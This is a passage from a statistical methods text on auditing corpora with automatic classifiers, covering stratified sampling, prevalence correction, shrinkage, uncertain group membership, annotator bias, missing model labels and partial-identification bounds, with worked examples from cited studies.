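If a classifier gives scores, the auditor can divide each group into several score bands instead of two. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using data with complete human labels, including people's preferences between chatbot answers. They divided each existing group, such as a task category, into ten bands and labelled a quarter of the items, sampling in proportion to the size of each band. Compared with averaging these human labels, adding the best correction of the kind used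 in prediction-powered inference reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because sorting by score had already used most of the information in the scores.

Giving some bands more labels than their size warranted sometimes helped more, but it raised the error where scores were confident and human labels still varied. An auditor should expect the same problem in a dialect, where a classifier may be confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bands. That is sound advice for human preferences, which split far more evenly than a rare attitude does. At 1% prevalence, proportional sampling finds few positives, so the auditor has more reason to oversample.

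They also used a first round of labels to decide how to allocate the rest. This lowered the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight tests on preferences. For the question-answering systems, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, because the same labels had helped choose the sample.

### Looking for what the classifier missed

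When a category is very rare, a sample small enough for people to read may contain no missed positives. Rafe and Das (2026) faced this problem in *Counting the Uncounted* when they searched 5,018,079 Texas police reports for crashes that involved a pregnant person. A keyword search flagged 6,840 reports, and a language model confirmed 5,333 of them.

They applied the adjusted count only to the flagged reports, of which 78% were true cases. In the full set, only about one report in a thousand was a true case, so even a tiny error in f would have greatly distorted the estimate.

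To estimate how many reports the keywords had missed, they ran the model on 499,306 random unflagged reports. It picked out 45, of which people checked 42 and confirmed 14. Scaled up to all unflagged reports, that gives about 148 missed reports and a corrected total of 5,467. Having people read 1,000 random unflagged reports instead would have had about a 3% chance of finding at least one missed case.

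The model could also have missed cases. Rafe and Das had people read 1,446 of the reports it had rejected, concentrating on those it had come closest to accepting. None clearly described a pregnancy. They also calculated that if the model had found only half of the cases among unflagged reports, the total would rise by 3%, to 5,615.

This result is reassuring largely because police officers who mention a pregnancy nearly always use a form of the word "pregnant". Contempt and concern for justice have no such keyword, so a corpus auditor has to expect many more misses, especially in a dialect whose vocabulary the classifier doesn't recognize.

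### Pinterest's daily measurements

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that went to content violating a given policy. Each day, the system samples items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from a separate model. A language model labels the sampled items, and the system weights each one by the inverse of its selection probability.

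In three policy areas, sampling by risk score made the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11 times as large. The score affects only which items the system draws, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the score in a simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value while the intervals widened by 27% and then 63%. The same should hold for a dialect that the classifier scores poorly.

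Relying too heavily on the score to select items makes the estimate less precise. Raising the score to the fourth power produced a sample in which a fifth of the items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A handful of items with tiny selection probabilities, and therefore enormous weights, dominated the estimate.

Auditors can also use the daily sample to make separate estimates by country or by age of content, without drawing a new sample. Estimates for segments with few sampled items are imprecise, so an auditor interested in a rare dialect should still sample it separately.

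Because a language model provides the labels, its errors carry over into the estimate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a model with s = 0.9 and an f of only 0.1% makes more false detections than correct ones, and the measured prevalence is 90% too high. Measuring such a small f takes many harmless examples, since people would have to check 10,000 to find about ten false detections. Dobi and colleagues therefore set the size of their validation samples by the number of harmless items.

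A validation set built from whatever labelled items are available can also give the wrong f. Suppose f is 1% for the most popular tenth of items, which get 90% of the views, and 0.1% for the rest. The average over items is 0.19%, but the average over views, which determines the error in the estimate, is 0.91%. An auditor who measures prevalence by words instead of documents has the same problem if the classifier makes more mistakes on long documents. Pinterest avoids this problem by drawing its validation items from the daily sample and giving them the same weights as in that sample.

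Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It applies the adjusted count when the estimated f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the language model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the measurement must detect. At the first threshold, roughly one detection in ten is false. Both groups in the running example far exceed that threshold, with f at 34% of the raw count in A and 83% in the dialect.

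The first condition does not account for missed positives. With s = 0.6 and f = 0, the figure would be 40% too low, but the condition would never trigger a correction. Pinterest mainly uses the figure to track a daily trend, and a steady undercount does little harm to that. An audit that reports a level or compares dialects must also check s separately in each group.

### Partial pooling across groups

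Some groups will have too few labels for a useful estimate of their own. *Partial pooling*, also called shrinkage, moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups:

pooled estimate = ω × the group's own estimate + (1 − ω) × the average over groups, where ω = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the group's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of true prevalence between groups. The noisier a group's estimate, the closer it moves to the average. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) applies this shrinkage to tuned prediction-powered estimates and sets the amount from the data.

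Suppose prevalence averages 5% across many communities, with a standard deviation of 2 points. In one community, people label 100 documents and find 12 in the category. The estimate from these labels alone is 12% with a standard error of 3.2 points, so ω is 0.27 and the pooled estimate is 6.9%. With 1,000 labels and the same 12%, the pooled estimate would be 10.5%.

If this community is like the others, the 12% figure probably reflects sampling error, and 6.9% is the better estimate. If its true prevalence is 12%, pooled estimates will be about 5 points too low on average, and more labels from other communities would not reduce that error. The extra precision comes entirely from assuming that the groups are alike, and the estimate for the smallest group relies most on that assumption.

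*Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models* (2026) criticises the usual version of this method for treating a group far from all the others as improbable, when such groups occur in practice. It instead chooses a separate weight for each group to minimise that group's estimated error. However, the evidence that a small dialect differs from the rest must still come from its own few labels.

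Rafe and Das pooled in this way across the 254 counties of Texas, moving the estimates for counties with few drivers towards the state rate of 1.26 documented pregnancies per 1,000 female drivers in crashes. Rates in the ten largest counties ranged from 0.42 to 3.45, a factor of about eight. Rates in small counties may well vary as much, but the method pulls their estimates towards 1.26 regardless.

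An auditor can pool error rates with the same formula, but pooling helps little when the rates vary as widely between dialects as the false-positive rates of the image-prompt filter NSFW-T. In that case, τ is large and ω is close to one unless a dialect has very few labels. An auditor who pools prevalence estimates should publish each group's unpooled estimate and interval next to the pooled one. Pooling moves the groups' estimates closer together, so similar pooled estimates are poor evidence that an attitude is equally common in two communities.

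## When group membership or the human labels are uncertain

Sampling within groups gives a sound estimate for the documents that a dialect detector assigns to the dialect, but many of those documents may be in standard English. Human labelers may also misread the dialect in the same way as the classifier. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not fix either problem.

### Groups that a detector assigns

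Web pages rarely state the author's dialect or community, so auditors infer it from the text, the web domain or the author's name. In the running example, 90,000 of 100,000 documents are in standard English, where the false-positive rate f is 2%, and 10,000 are in a dialect, where f is 12%. Suppose a detector recognises 70% of the dialect documents and wrongly assigns 5% of the standard English ones to the dialect. It then puts 11,500 documents in the dialect, of which only 7,000 (61%) belong there. The false-positive rates measured in the two detected groups are mixtures:

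f in the detected dialect = 0.61 × 12% + 0.39 × 2% = 8.1%

f in the other documents = 0.03 × 12% + 0.97 × 2% = 2.3%

A gap of 10 points now looks smaller than six. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, and prevalence is the same in both groups, then

measured gap = true gap × (a − b)

where a is the true dialect share of the documents assigned to the dialect and b is its share of the others. The same factor shrinks a real difference in prevalence between the groups, even if the human labels are perfect. On web text it can be very small. Deas and colleagues' annotators found dialect features in fewer than a third of the texts their detector had selected, so a 10-point gap there could appear as about 3 points.

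Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured this shrinkage. They used ten tools to infer the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names, then compared the results with the race the voters had reported. The share of registered Democrats was 52.9 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. Assigning each voter the race a tool rated most likely shrank this gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool. Weighting voters by the probability of each race shrank it by 58% to 81%.

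BIRDiE, an estimator that models race and party together, came within 3 points of the true gap. It assumes that party is unrelated to name among people of the same race and area. The equivalent assumption for a dialect detector is that, within the dialect, the classifier is no more likely to flag documents the detector recognises than ones it misses. This is implausible because the detector and the classifier use the same words as input.

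When the two are related, the measured gap can also be too large. Suppose half of the dialect documents have many dialect features and an f of 20%, while the other half have few and an f of 4%. A strict detector that finds only the documents with many features would give an f of 20% for the dialect and 2.1% for everything else, a gap of 18 points instead of the true 10.

Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) offer a better approach in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*. They check whether an automatic system treats groups alike when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. To do this, they estimate each group's prevalence separately among the people who receive each output, with the corrections used for estimating the prevalence of other categories.

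In the running example, the classifier flags 6,750 documents, and the detector assigns 18.87% of them to the dialect. Correcting for the detector's sensitivity (0.70) and false positive rate (0.05) gives (0.1887 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05) = 21.3%, or 1,440 dialect documents. The same calculation for the unflagged documents gives 8,560. The classifier therefore flags 1,440 of 10,000 dialect documents, or 14.4%, which matches the true rate. Using the detector's assignments without correction gives 11.1%.

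The auditor can measure the detector's error rates separately among flagged and unflagged documents, so the method still works if the detector and classifier make related mistakes. Repeating the calculation on documents that people have labelled harmless gives f for the dialect. These steps require some documents whose dialect is known and a reasonably good detector. Fabris and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Kallus and colleagues that such comparisons are unreliable when the available clues reveal little about group membership.

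Inferring group membership from names has the advantage of not relying on the text. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that language models given a full name and location infer the race of US voters with up to 83.8% accuracy. The usual method, which combines names with census data on neighbourhoods, reaches 78.0% and disproportionately labels Black voters in wealthy neighbourhoods as white, so its errors depend on income. Even a correct guess about race does not establish dialect, since many Black Americans write mostly in standard English.

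### Two definitions of the same group

A group's name can also mean different things in the validation set and the corpus. Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*, study this problem without assuming that either definition is the true one. They asked 955 American adults a new federal question that combines race and ethnicity, and compared the responses with their earlier answers to the older two-part version. The two answers differed for 12% of respondents.

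The researchers then calculated the possible range of diabetes rates among people who are Hispanic under the new question, using only how the answers to the old and new questions overlapped and how common diabetes was under the old one. The rate could be anywhere from 9% to 39%. In the survey it was 13.6%.

An auditor who borrows a published error rate for "African American English" has the same difficulty if the benchmark defines the dialect differently. Suppose the classifier flags 12 of every 100 harmless documents in the benchmark, so f is 12%, and 10 of every 100 fall outside the auditor's narrower definition. If the 12 flagged documents include all 10 of those, f under the narrower definition is 2/90, or 2.2%. If they include none, it is 12/90, or 13.3%. The auditor can measure the difference by applying both definitions to the same sample. Statistical agencies do something similar,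 called bridging, when they change a census question.

### Documents that a model does not label

Language models sometimes refuse to label a document, or they give an answer that fits no category. In Pipal and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, assigned one of the study's four categories to only 49% of the voters. It refused for 21%, answered "Unknown" for 29%, and chose some other category for about 1%.

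Haiku left 75% of Black voters unlabelled but only 18% of Hispanic voters. Black voters made up a quarter of the sample, but only 9.7% of the labels Haiku assigned were "Black". The published figures imply that about 12.8% of the labelled voters were actually Black, so roughly four fifths of the shortfall came from missing labels and one fifth from wrong ones.

Within a racial group, missing labels also depended on age. Haiku disproportionately answered "Unknown" for older Black voters and refused more often for younger ones. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the difference was 10.3 years when race was assigned using Haiku's labels. Missing labels accounted for 4.4 of the 6 extra years. A single misclassification matrix cannot correct this because it does not account for age.

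Asking the model again does not help much. When Pipal and colleagues repeated the question for 200 voters, Haiku again gave no label for 101 of the 103 it had left unlabelled the first time. In a separate test, rewording the request raised the share of voters it labelled from 50% to 82%, but accuracy among labelled voters fell from 80% to 61%.

These rates apply to guessing race from names. In an audit of attitudes, a model trained to avoid harmful content may be likeliest to refuse the very documents the auditor wants to count. Suppose 5% of 100,000 documents are hateful, and the model refuses 40% of those and 2% of the rest. It leaves 3,900 documents unlabelled, of which 2,000 are hateful. Even if every label it does give is correct, the estimate depends on what the auditor does with the missing ones:

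| Treatment of the 3,900 unlabelled documents | Estimated prevalence (true value 5%) |
| --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 3.1% |
| Count them as harmless | 3.0% |
| Count them as hateful | 6.9% |
| Have people label a random 200 of them | 5.0% on average |

An overall refusal rate below 4% is thus enough to hide two fifths of the category.

The adjusted count can handle missing labels if the auditor counts them as "not flagged" in both the validation set and the corpus. Here s = 0.6 and f = 0, so the estimate is 3.0%/0.6 = 5%. If the auditor instead drops unlabelled documents from both sets, as many evaluation scripts do by default, s rises to 1 and the formula gives 3.1%, which is the prevalence among only the documents the model labelled.

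Counting unlabelled documents as "not flagged" works only if refusal rates within each category stay the same, but these can change with the group, the wording of the request and the version of the model. Having human readers label a random sample of these documents avoids this assumption. In the example, about 103 of 200 would be hateful, and the estimate would be 3.0% + 3.9% × 0.51 = 5.0%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. To compare groups, the auditor needs a random sample of unlabelled documents from each.

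A second classifier can also label the cases the first one leaves unlabelled, but it adds its own errors. When Pipal and colleagues used another tool for the voters Haiku had left unlabelled, the error in the age difference almost disappeared, but the estimated gap in party registration went from 19 points too small to 26 points too small.

Replies that software cannot parse, such as truncated ones, need the same treatment if rerunning them fails. They may be more common for long documents or unusual spellings. An audit should report refusals, "unknown" answers and unparsed replies separately for each group, since their causes can differ.

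### When annotators and classifier make the same mistake

The corrections so far all treat the human label as the truth, but that label can depend on what annotators know about the dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers made them explicitly aware that it was in African American English.

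If each tweet has one correct label, the change means that some labels were wrong, either with the hint or without it. Most likely, annotators who didn't get the hint mistook features of the dialect for hostility. Those who did may also have become more lenient because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. The lower rate of "offensive" labels isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

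A classifier trained on the uninformed labels learns to repeat their mistakes. Suppose an auditor then measures the classifier's error rates against the same kind of label. Of the 10,000 dialect documents in the running example, 500 are hostile. The classifier flags 300 of those and 1,140 of the 9,500 harmless ones. The annotators recognise all 500 hostile documents but mislabel 760 (8%) of the harmless ones as hostile, so they put prevalence at 12.6%. The table compares the case where the classifier also flags all 760 with the case where its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes.

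| | True value | Measured, same mistakes | Measured, unrelated mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True-positive rate (s) | 60% | 84% | 31% |
| False-positive rate (f) | 12% | 4.3% | 12% |
| Adjusted count | 5% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

The classifier looks much better than it is when its mistakes coincide with the annotators', and much worse when the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. In the first case, the gap in f between the dialect and standard English shrinks from 10 points to about 2. The corrected prevalence is 12.6% in both cases, because the adjusted count reproduces the share the annotators would have reported had they read everything. Prediction-powered inference and the human labels alone give the same figure. A high measured accuracy is therefore no evidence that the corrected prevalence is right.

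Adding annotators from the same population would average out individual mistakes but would not correct the misreading they share. They might agree with each other very well even when their labels are wrong.

### Learning from an imperfect reference

Medical researchers have long had this problem, because they judge new tests against older ones that also make mistakes. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) calls error rates measured this way "apparent" and works out what can be inferred from them about the true rates.

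If the error rates of the human labels are known, applying the adjusted count to those labels gives the prevalence. In the example, the annotators label 12.6% of the dialect documents hostile. They catch every hostile document (s = 1) and mislabel 8% of the non-hostile ones (f = 8%), so prevalence is (0.126 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08) = 5%.

The classifier's true error rates are harder to recover, because they depend on how often the classifier and the annotators err on the same documents. Obradović derives the narrowest possible bounds on such rates. In one of his examples, a reference test has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The reference and a new test are both positive for 45% of people and both negative for another 45%. Only the new test is positive for 5%, and only the reference is positive for the remaining 5%. The new test's apparent true-positive rate is 0.45/0.50 = 90%.

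Given the reference's error rates, half of the people are truly ill. The reference misses ill people who make up 5% of everyone tested, and wrongly flags healthy people who make up another 5%. At worst, the new test repeats all of these mistakes. The 45% of people who test positive on both tests then include the 5% wrongly flagged, so true s is (45 − 5)/50 = 80%, and the false-positive rate is 20%. At best, the new test repeats none of them, and the 5% whom only it flags are exactly the cases the reference missed. True s is then 100%, and the false-positive rate is 0%.

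Obradović narrows the range by assuming that whenever the reference is wrong about someone, the new test is more likely than not to make the same mistake. True s then lies between 80% and 90%, so the apparent 90% is the best case. This assumption is plausible for a classifier trained on labels from the same kind of annotator.

The range of possible true error rates can even exclude the apparent rate. Obradović reanalysed a study of a rapid COVID-19 test that missed 15.4% of the infections found by a laboratory test. If the laboratory test detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, the rapid test's true miss rate is between 20% and 23.9%.

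In the dialect example with shared mistakes, the same method puts the true f between 9.9% and 12%, compared with an apparent f of 4.3%. The classifier's s is much less certain, ranging from 60% to 100%. Knowing how often annotators wrongly label dialect documents hostile is therefore enough to reveal most of the false positives that the apparent f misses.

To learn the annotators' error rates, an auditor needs more reliable labels, such as those from fluent speakers of the dialect who reread a sample. These labels may contain mistakes too, and checking them would require another set. Obradović therefore allows a range of error rates instead of exact ones. In the example, if the annotators' f is between 4% and 8%, prevalence is between 5% and 9%.

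### Whose judgement defines the category

No one can tell from the labels alone that 12.6% is wrong, because the correct prevalence depends on how the audit defines hostility. If hostility is what readers outside the community perceive, prevalence is 12.6% and the classifier's s is 84%, but if it is what fluent speakers of the dialect understand the writer to mean, prevalence is 5%. An audit has to specify whose judgement it uses before anyone can calculate error rates, because they measure departures from that judgement.

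Some annotators disagree because they have misunderstood the text, for example by taking a friendly greeting for an insult, while others understand the greeting and still find it offensive because they have a different standard. To separate the two, an auditor can ask annotators to paraphrase each document before rating it, or explain unfamiliar expressions to them and see whether the ratings change. A correction should not remove the disagreement that remains after misunderstandings are accounted for.

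*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) estimates a separate figure for each group of annotators. Annotators rated Reddit comments and emails on a scale from 1 to 5. Men found the comments slightly more offensive than women did (1.77 and 1.58 on average), and age mattered more than gender. Annotators aged 18 to 29 gave the highest offensiveness rating to a comment that called women's studies dumb, while most of those aged 50 and over gave it the lowest.

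Mehrotra and colleagues then tried to estimate each age group's average rating, using intervals meant to contain that average at least 90% of the time. For offensiveness, intervals based only on the direct ratings of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, contained it 11.7% of the time. Telling the model to answer as a member of the group raised this only to 13.3%. Correcting the model's ratings with a small number of human ratings from each group raised it to 95%.

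Their own method collects more human ratings from the groups for which the model's errors are largest. For offensiveness, this reduced the average error for annotators aged 50 and over from 5.6 to 5.2 points, but raised the average error over all three age groups from 3.9 to 6.0 points. An auditor who cares equally about every community is better off dividing the ratings evenly.

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached the more reassuring conclusion that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. They compared labels from three language models with those of individual annotators on four tasks, two of which used the same collection of ratings as Mehrotra and colleagues. The models agreed somewhat more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators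 on one of the toxicity tasks. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one demographic group over another were all between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among annotators predicted the models' agreement far better than gender, race or education did.

The two results are compatible, partly because Brown and colleagues did not test age and used older models. They also measured agreement on single labels, which can be equal for two groups even if the count is wrong for both. Suppose one group of readers finds 20 of 100 comments offensive, and another finds those 20 and another 20 offensive. A model that flags the first 20 and 10 of the others agrees with each group on 90 comments, but its count of 30 is 10 too high for the first group and 10 too low for the second. Equal agreement across groups therefore does not validate a prevalence estimate for any community.

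Neither study compares how speakers and non-speakers of a dialect read text written in it. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-white annotators into one group, which had 65 members for offensiveness. Their finding therefore does not contradict Sap and colleagues' experiment.

The purpose of the audit should determine whose judgement counts. The auditor needs readers who understand a community's writers to find out what attitudes those writers express, but a sample of the public to find out how many documents the public would consider offensive. A panel of whoever is available suits neither purpose. A majority vote makes the problem worse, because on a panel with two outsiders and one community member, the outsiders decide every case on which they agree.

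If both judgements matter, the audit should publish both estimates. Each requires its own labels, because a correction based on one community's labels can recover only that community's count. With two groups of documents, two communities of readers and 400 labels for each combination, the audit needs 1,600 labels.

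## Computing bounds when a group's error rates are only partly known

An audit needs more labels for each dialect and community of readers it covers, and for some groups the auditor will have none. The auditor still has a raw count for these groups and usually knows something about the classifier, such as its error rates on constructed sentences or in other dialects. This is too little to calculate a group's prevalence, but it can rule out many values. The auditor can report *bounds*, the lowest and highest prevalence compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. The range between them is the *identified set*, and economists call this approach *partial identification*.

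### From data errors to misclassification

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, applied partial identification to data that contain errors. Statisticians had long looked for estimators that a few bad data points could not change much. Horowitz and Manski questioned why anyone should report a single number when, under the assumptions behind such estimators, the data don't determine the true value.

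An earlier version of the article, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), shows that if at most a fraction λ of the data is wrong, the true share of a category lies within λ of the observed share. Without a limit of this kind, any true share is consistent with the data.

In the running example, 5% of the documents in the dialect (group B) are true positives for the category being measured, but the classifier flags 14.4% and mislabels 13.4% of all documents in the dialect. An auditor who knew only that at most 13.4% of the labels were wrong could conclude that prevalence lies between 1.0% and 27.8%. If the auditor instead assumed that the share of wrong labels in group B was no higher than the 2.9% in standard English (group A), the bounds would be 11.5% and 17.3%, both far above the true 5%.

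A limit on the total share of errors does not distinguish misses from false alarms. *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) works with the misclassification matrix, so an analyst can enter whatever is known about particular kinds of error as restrictions on the matrix's entries. For a yes-or-no category, these restrictions are limits on s and f. Molinari applied the method to survey answers about types of pension plan.

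Horowitz and Manski's limits are special cases of these restrictions. An appendix to *Skip sequencing* (2008) explains that limiting the total share of errors is the same as setting a minimum accuracy for the classifier. Horowitz and Manski also derived narrower bounds for errors that occur independently of the true values. An auditor would get the same bounds by assuming that the classifier labels at least a share 1 − λ of each category correctly.

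### Why Stoye bounds sensitivity

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, authorities knew about infections only among people who had taken a test, and the tests missed some of those infections. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) used such data to calculate bounds on the infection rate for the whole population. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test. With no assumption about untested people, the upper and lower bounds were more than 99 percentage points apart.

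Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, because most tests went to people with symptoms or known contacts. This assumption and another about the tests' accuracy put the infection rate in Illinois between 0.1% and 51.7%.

An auditor can compute bounds in the same way when a language model refuses to label some documents. In the earlier hate-speech example, counting the refused documents first as harmless and then as hateful gave bounds of 3.0% and 6.9%. If refused documents are at least as likely to be hateful as labelled ones, the lower bound rises to 3.1%.

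Stoye (2021), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected to Manski and Molinari's assumption that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. This share, the *negative predictive value*, depends on how many of the tested people are infected, so limiting it also limits prevalence directly. If up to 40% of people with negative results may be infected, the upper bound on prevalence cannot fall below 40%, even if every test comes back negative.

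The assumption also had consequences that were easy to overlook. If a tenth of tests were positive, it would imply that the tests detected only 22% to 53% of infections, which Stoye considers far too low. In New York, it would imply that the tests' sensitivity rose from between 28% and 61% on 16 March to between 63% and 87% on 6 April.

Stoye instead assumed that the tests detected between 70% and 95% of infections, a range that medical research supported at the time. This lowered the upper bound for Illinois from 46% to 13% for 16 March and from 52% to 28% for 6 April. The implied negative predictive value for 6 April was between 90% and 99%, which experts would have found unremarkable. The method allows sensitivity to vary within the assumed range.

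The same choice arises in a corpus audit. Suppose an auditor assumes that 1% to 5% of unflagged documents belong to the category. If the classifier flags nothing, the auditor will report a prevalence of at least 1%, even if no document belongs. Limits on s and f do not rule out a prevalence of zero in advance. They are also closer to what researchers publish about classifiers, although many papers report precision, which depends on prevalence, instead of f.

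### The bounds for one group

Suppose the auditor knows that a group's true-positive rate s lies between s_L and s_U and its false-positive rate f lies between f_L and f_U, with s_L greater than f_U. Each pair of s and f gives one prevalence through the adjusted count, (q − f)/(s − f).

That prevalence falls as f rises, because more of the flags must then be false alarms. It also falls as s rises, because fewer members of the category are needed to produce the remaining flags. The slopes with respect to f and s are −(s − q)/(s − f)² and −(q − f)/(s − f)², and neither is positive when q lies between f and s. The bounds are therefore

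lowest prevalence = (q − f_U)/(s_U − f_U)

highest prevalence = (q − f_L)/(s_L − f_L)

A result below 0 becomes 0, and a result above 1 becomes 1. Obradović gives an equivalent formula for a medical test whose sensitivity and specificity each lie in a known range.

The raw count also restricts the error rates, because it is a weighted average of s and f and must lie between them. When the classifier flags 14.4% of a dialect, f cannot be above 14.4%, and s cannot be below it. If the whole assumed range for f lies above the raw count, or the whole range for s lies below it, at least one assumption is false.

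Clipping a negative lower bound to zero is harmless here, although clipping can bias a single estimate. The lower bound is negative when f_U is greater than q. But f cannot exceed q, and its highest possible value, f = q, gives a prevalence of zero.

The lower bound assumes that s and f are both high, as in a classifier that flags a lot of text, and the upper bound assumes that both are low, as in one that flags little. Knowing how s and f are related narrows the bounds only if it rules out at least one of these cases. In Obradović's earlier example, the new test's false-positive rate falls from 20% to 0% as its sensitivity rises from 80% to 100%. If 30% of people test positive, prevalence is between 16.7% and 30%. Treating the two ranges as unrelated would give 12.5% to 37.5%.

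That relationship would hold if the classifier differed across dialects only in how accurate it is. But it may also flag more of everything in some dialects, which raises s and f together. An auditor who can't rule this out has to use the wider bounds.

### Bounds for the dialect and for the corpus

In the running example, suppose the auditor has established that prevalence in group A is 5% but has no labels from group B. Group B's dialect makes up 10% of the corpus, so the corpus prevalence is 4.5% plus a tenth of group B's prevalence. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

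| Assumption about the dialect (B) | Prevalence in B | Prevalence in the corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing known | 0–100% | 4.5–14.5% |
| Better than chance (s_B above f_B) | 0–100% | 4.5–14.5% |
| s_B at least 0.5 | 0–28.8% | 4.5–7.4% |
| f_B at most 0.12 | 2.7–28.8% | 4.8–7.4% |
| f_B at least 0.02 and s_B at most 0.8 | 3.5–25.8% | 4.9–7.1% |

Assuming that the classifier is better than chance does not narrow the bounds. The classifier could flag 14.4% of the dialect's documents because none belong to the category and f_B is 14.4%, or because all of them belong and it finds only 14.4% of them.

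Most of the narrowing comes from the assumption that the classifier flags at least half of the documents in the category. The category's share can then be at most twice the flagged share, or 28.8%. An upper limit on f_B raises the lower bound only if the limit is below the flagged share, so knowing that f_B was at most 0.15 would not change the bound.

The corpus bounds in the last row are close enough to be usable. They are 2.2 points apart because B, whose own range is wide, makes up only a tenth of the corpus. If B made up 30%, the same assumptions would give bounds of 4.6% and about 11%. When several groups have uncertain error rates, the auditor multiplies each group's bounds by its share of the corpus and adds the results. These bounds are calculated as if the raw counts were exact, so including sampling error would widen them.

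In the same row, the dialect's prevalence could be anywhere from 1.5 points lower than that of standard English to almost 21 points higher, so the auditor can't say in which group the attitude is more common. Economists face the same problem when they compare countries. *Estimating Income Poverty in the Presence of Missing Data and Measurement Error* (2009) uses a limit on how many people the surveys misclassify to derive bounds on the poverty rates of ten European countries, and examines how much the comparisons between countries depend on such errors.

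### Several categories

With more than two categories, an auditor can compute the bounds numerically. In *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error*, Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues (2020) express the task as a *linear programme*, the problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

The unknowns are the shares of documents with each combination of true category and classifier label. Write φ(x, y) for the share that truly belongs to category x and gets label y. Three categories and three labels give nine cells, which have to satisfy these constraints:

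- No cell is negative.
- For each label, the cells with that label add up to the share the classifier reported.
- The cells respect the assumed limits on the error rates. For example, if the classifier labels at most 5% of neutral documents as left-leaning, then φ(neutral, left) is at most 0.05 times the sum of the three neutral cells.

The true left-leaning share is the sum of the three cells whose true category is left. Software minimises this sum to find the lower bound and maximises it to find the upper bound. The equation p = Mπ multiplies unknown error rates by unknown shares, so treating both as unknowns would make the problem nonlinear. Each cell is already the product of a rate and a share, so using the cells as the unknowns keeps the problem linear.

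The two results are exact bounds. If two sets of cells satisfy the constraints, any weighted average of them does too, so every value between the lowest and the highest is possible.

In an earlier example, a classifier reported 11.9% of a corpus as left-leaning, 5.7% as right-leaning and 82.4% as neutral. Suppose the auditor no longer knows the misclassification matrix but can justify these limits:

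- The classifier labels at least 60% of left-leaning documents and at least 60% of right-leaning ones correctly.
- It labels at most 10% of left-leaning documents as right, and at most 15% of right-leaning ones as left.
- It labels at most 5% of neutral documents as left and at most 3% as right.

The linear programme gives these bounds:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
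| Left share | 6.3% | 19.8% | 10% |
| Right share | 1.4% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Left and right together | 10.4% | 29.3% | 15% |
| Left minus right | −3.2 points | 18.5 points | 5 points |

The left share can be as low as 6.3% only if many right-leaning documents are labelled "left", which requires a right share of 9.5%. Adding the lowest left share to the lowest right share therefore gives a combined share, 7.6%, that is impossible under these limits. The programme accounts for this because it handles all the cells at once.

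An auditor can add or remove an assumption by changing one line. Finkelstein and colleagues list several linear assumptions, including a limit on the total share of errors and a restriction to errors in only one direction. They also discuss ordered scales, on which small errors may be more likely than large ones. In their demonstration on a scale from 0 to 5, one assumption was that at most 1% of observations were wrong by more than two points. An auditor who grades documents by strength of hostility could use a similar limit.

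Sometimes no set of cells satisfies all the constraints, as in the earlier example where the corrected right-leaning share was negative. The software then reports that the problem has no solution, and the auditor knows that some assumption is wrong.

Independence assumptions are harder to include. If two classifiers label every document and the auditor assumes that their errors are independent within each category, the constraints generally multiply unknowns together. For such cases, Finkelstein and colleagues show how to compute looser bounds that still contain the true value if the assumptions hold.

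### Learning from other groups or from agreement

Some methods use the groups as a source of information. Henry, Kitamura and Salanié (2014), in *Partial identification of finite mixtures in econometric models*, study data that mix several hidden types. They assume that some observed variable changes the proportions of the types but not the distribution of outcomes within each type. In a corpus audit, the hidden types are documents inside and outside the category, and the observed variable is the group, so the assumption means that s and f are the same in every group.

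If it held, the raw counts from different groups would restrict the shared error rates. The classifier flags 5.9% of documents in A and 14.4% in B, so f could be at most 5.9% and s at least 14.4%. Subtracting A's counting equation from B's gives

q_B − q_A = (π_B − π_A)(s − f)

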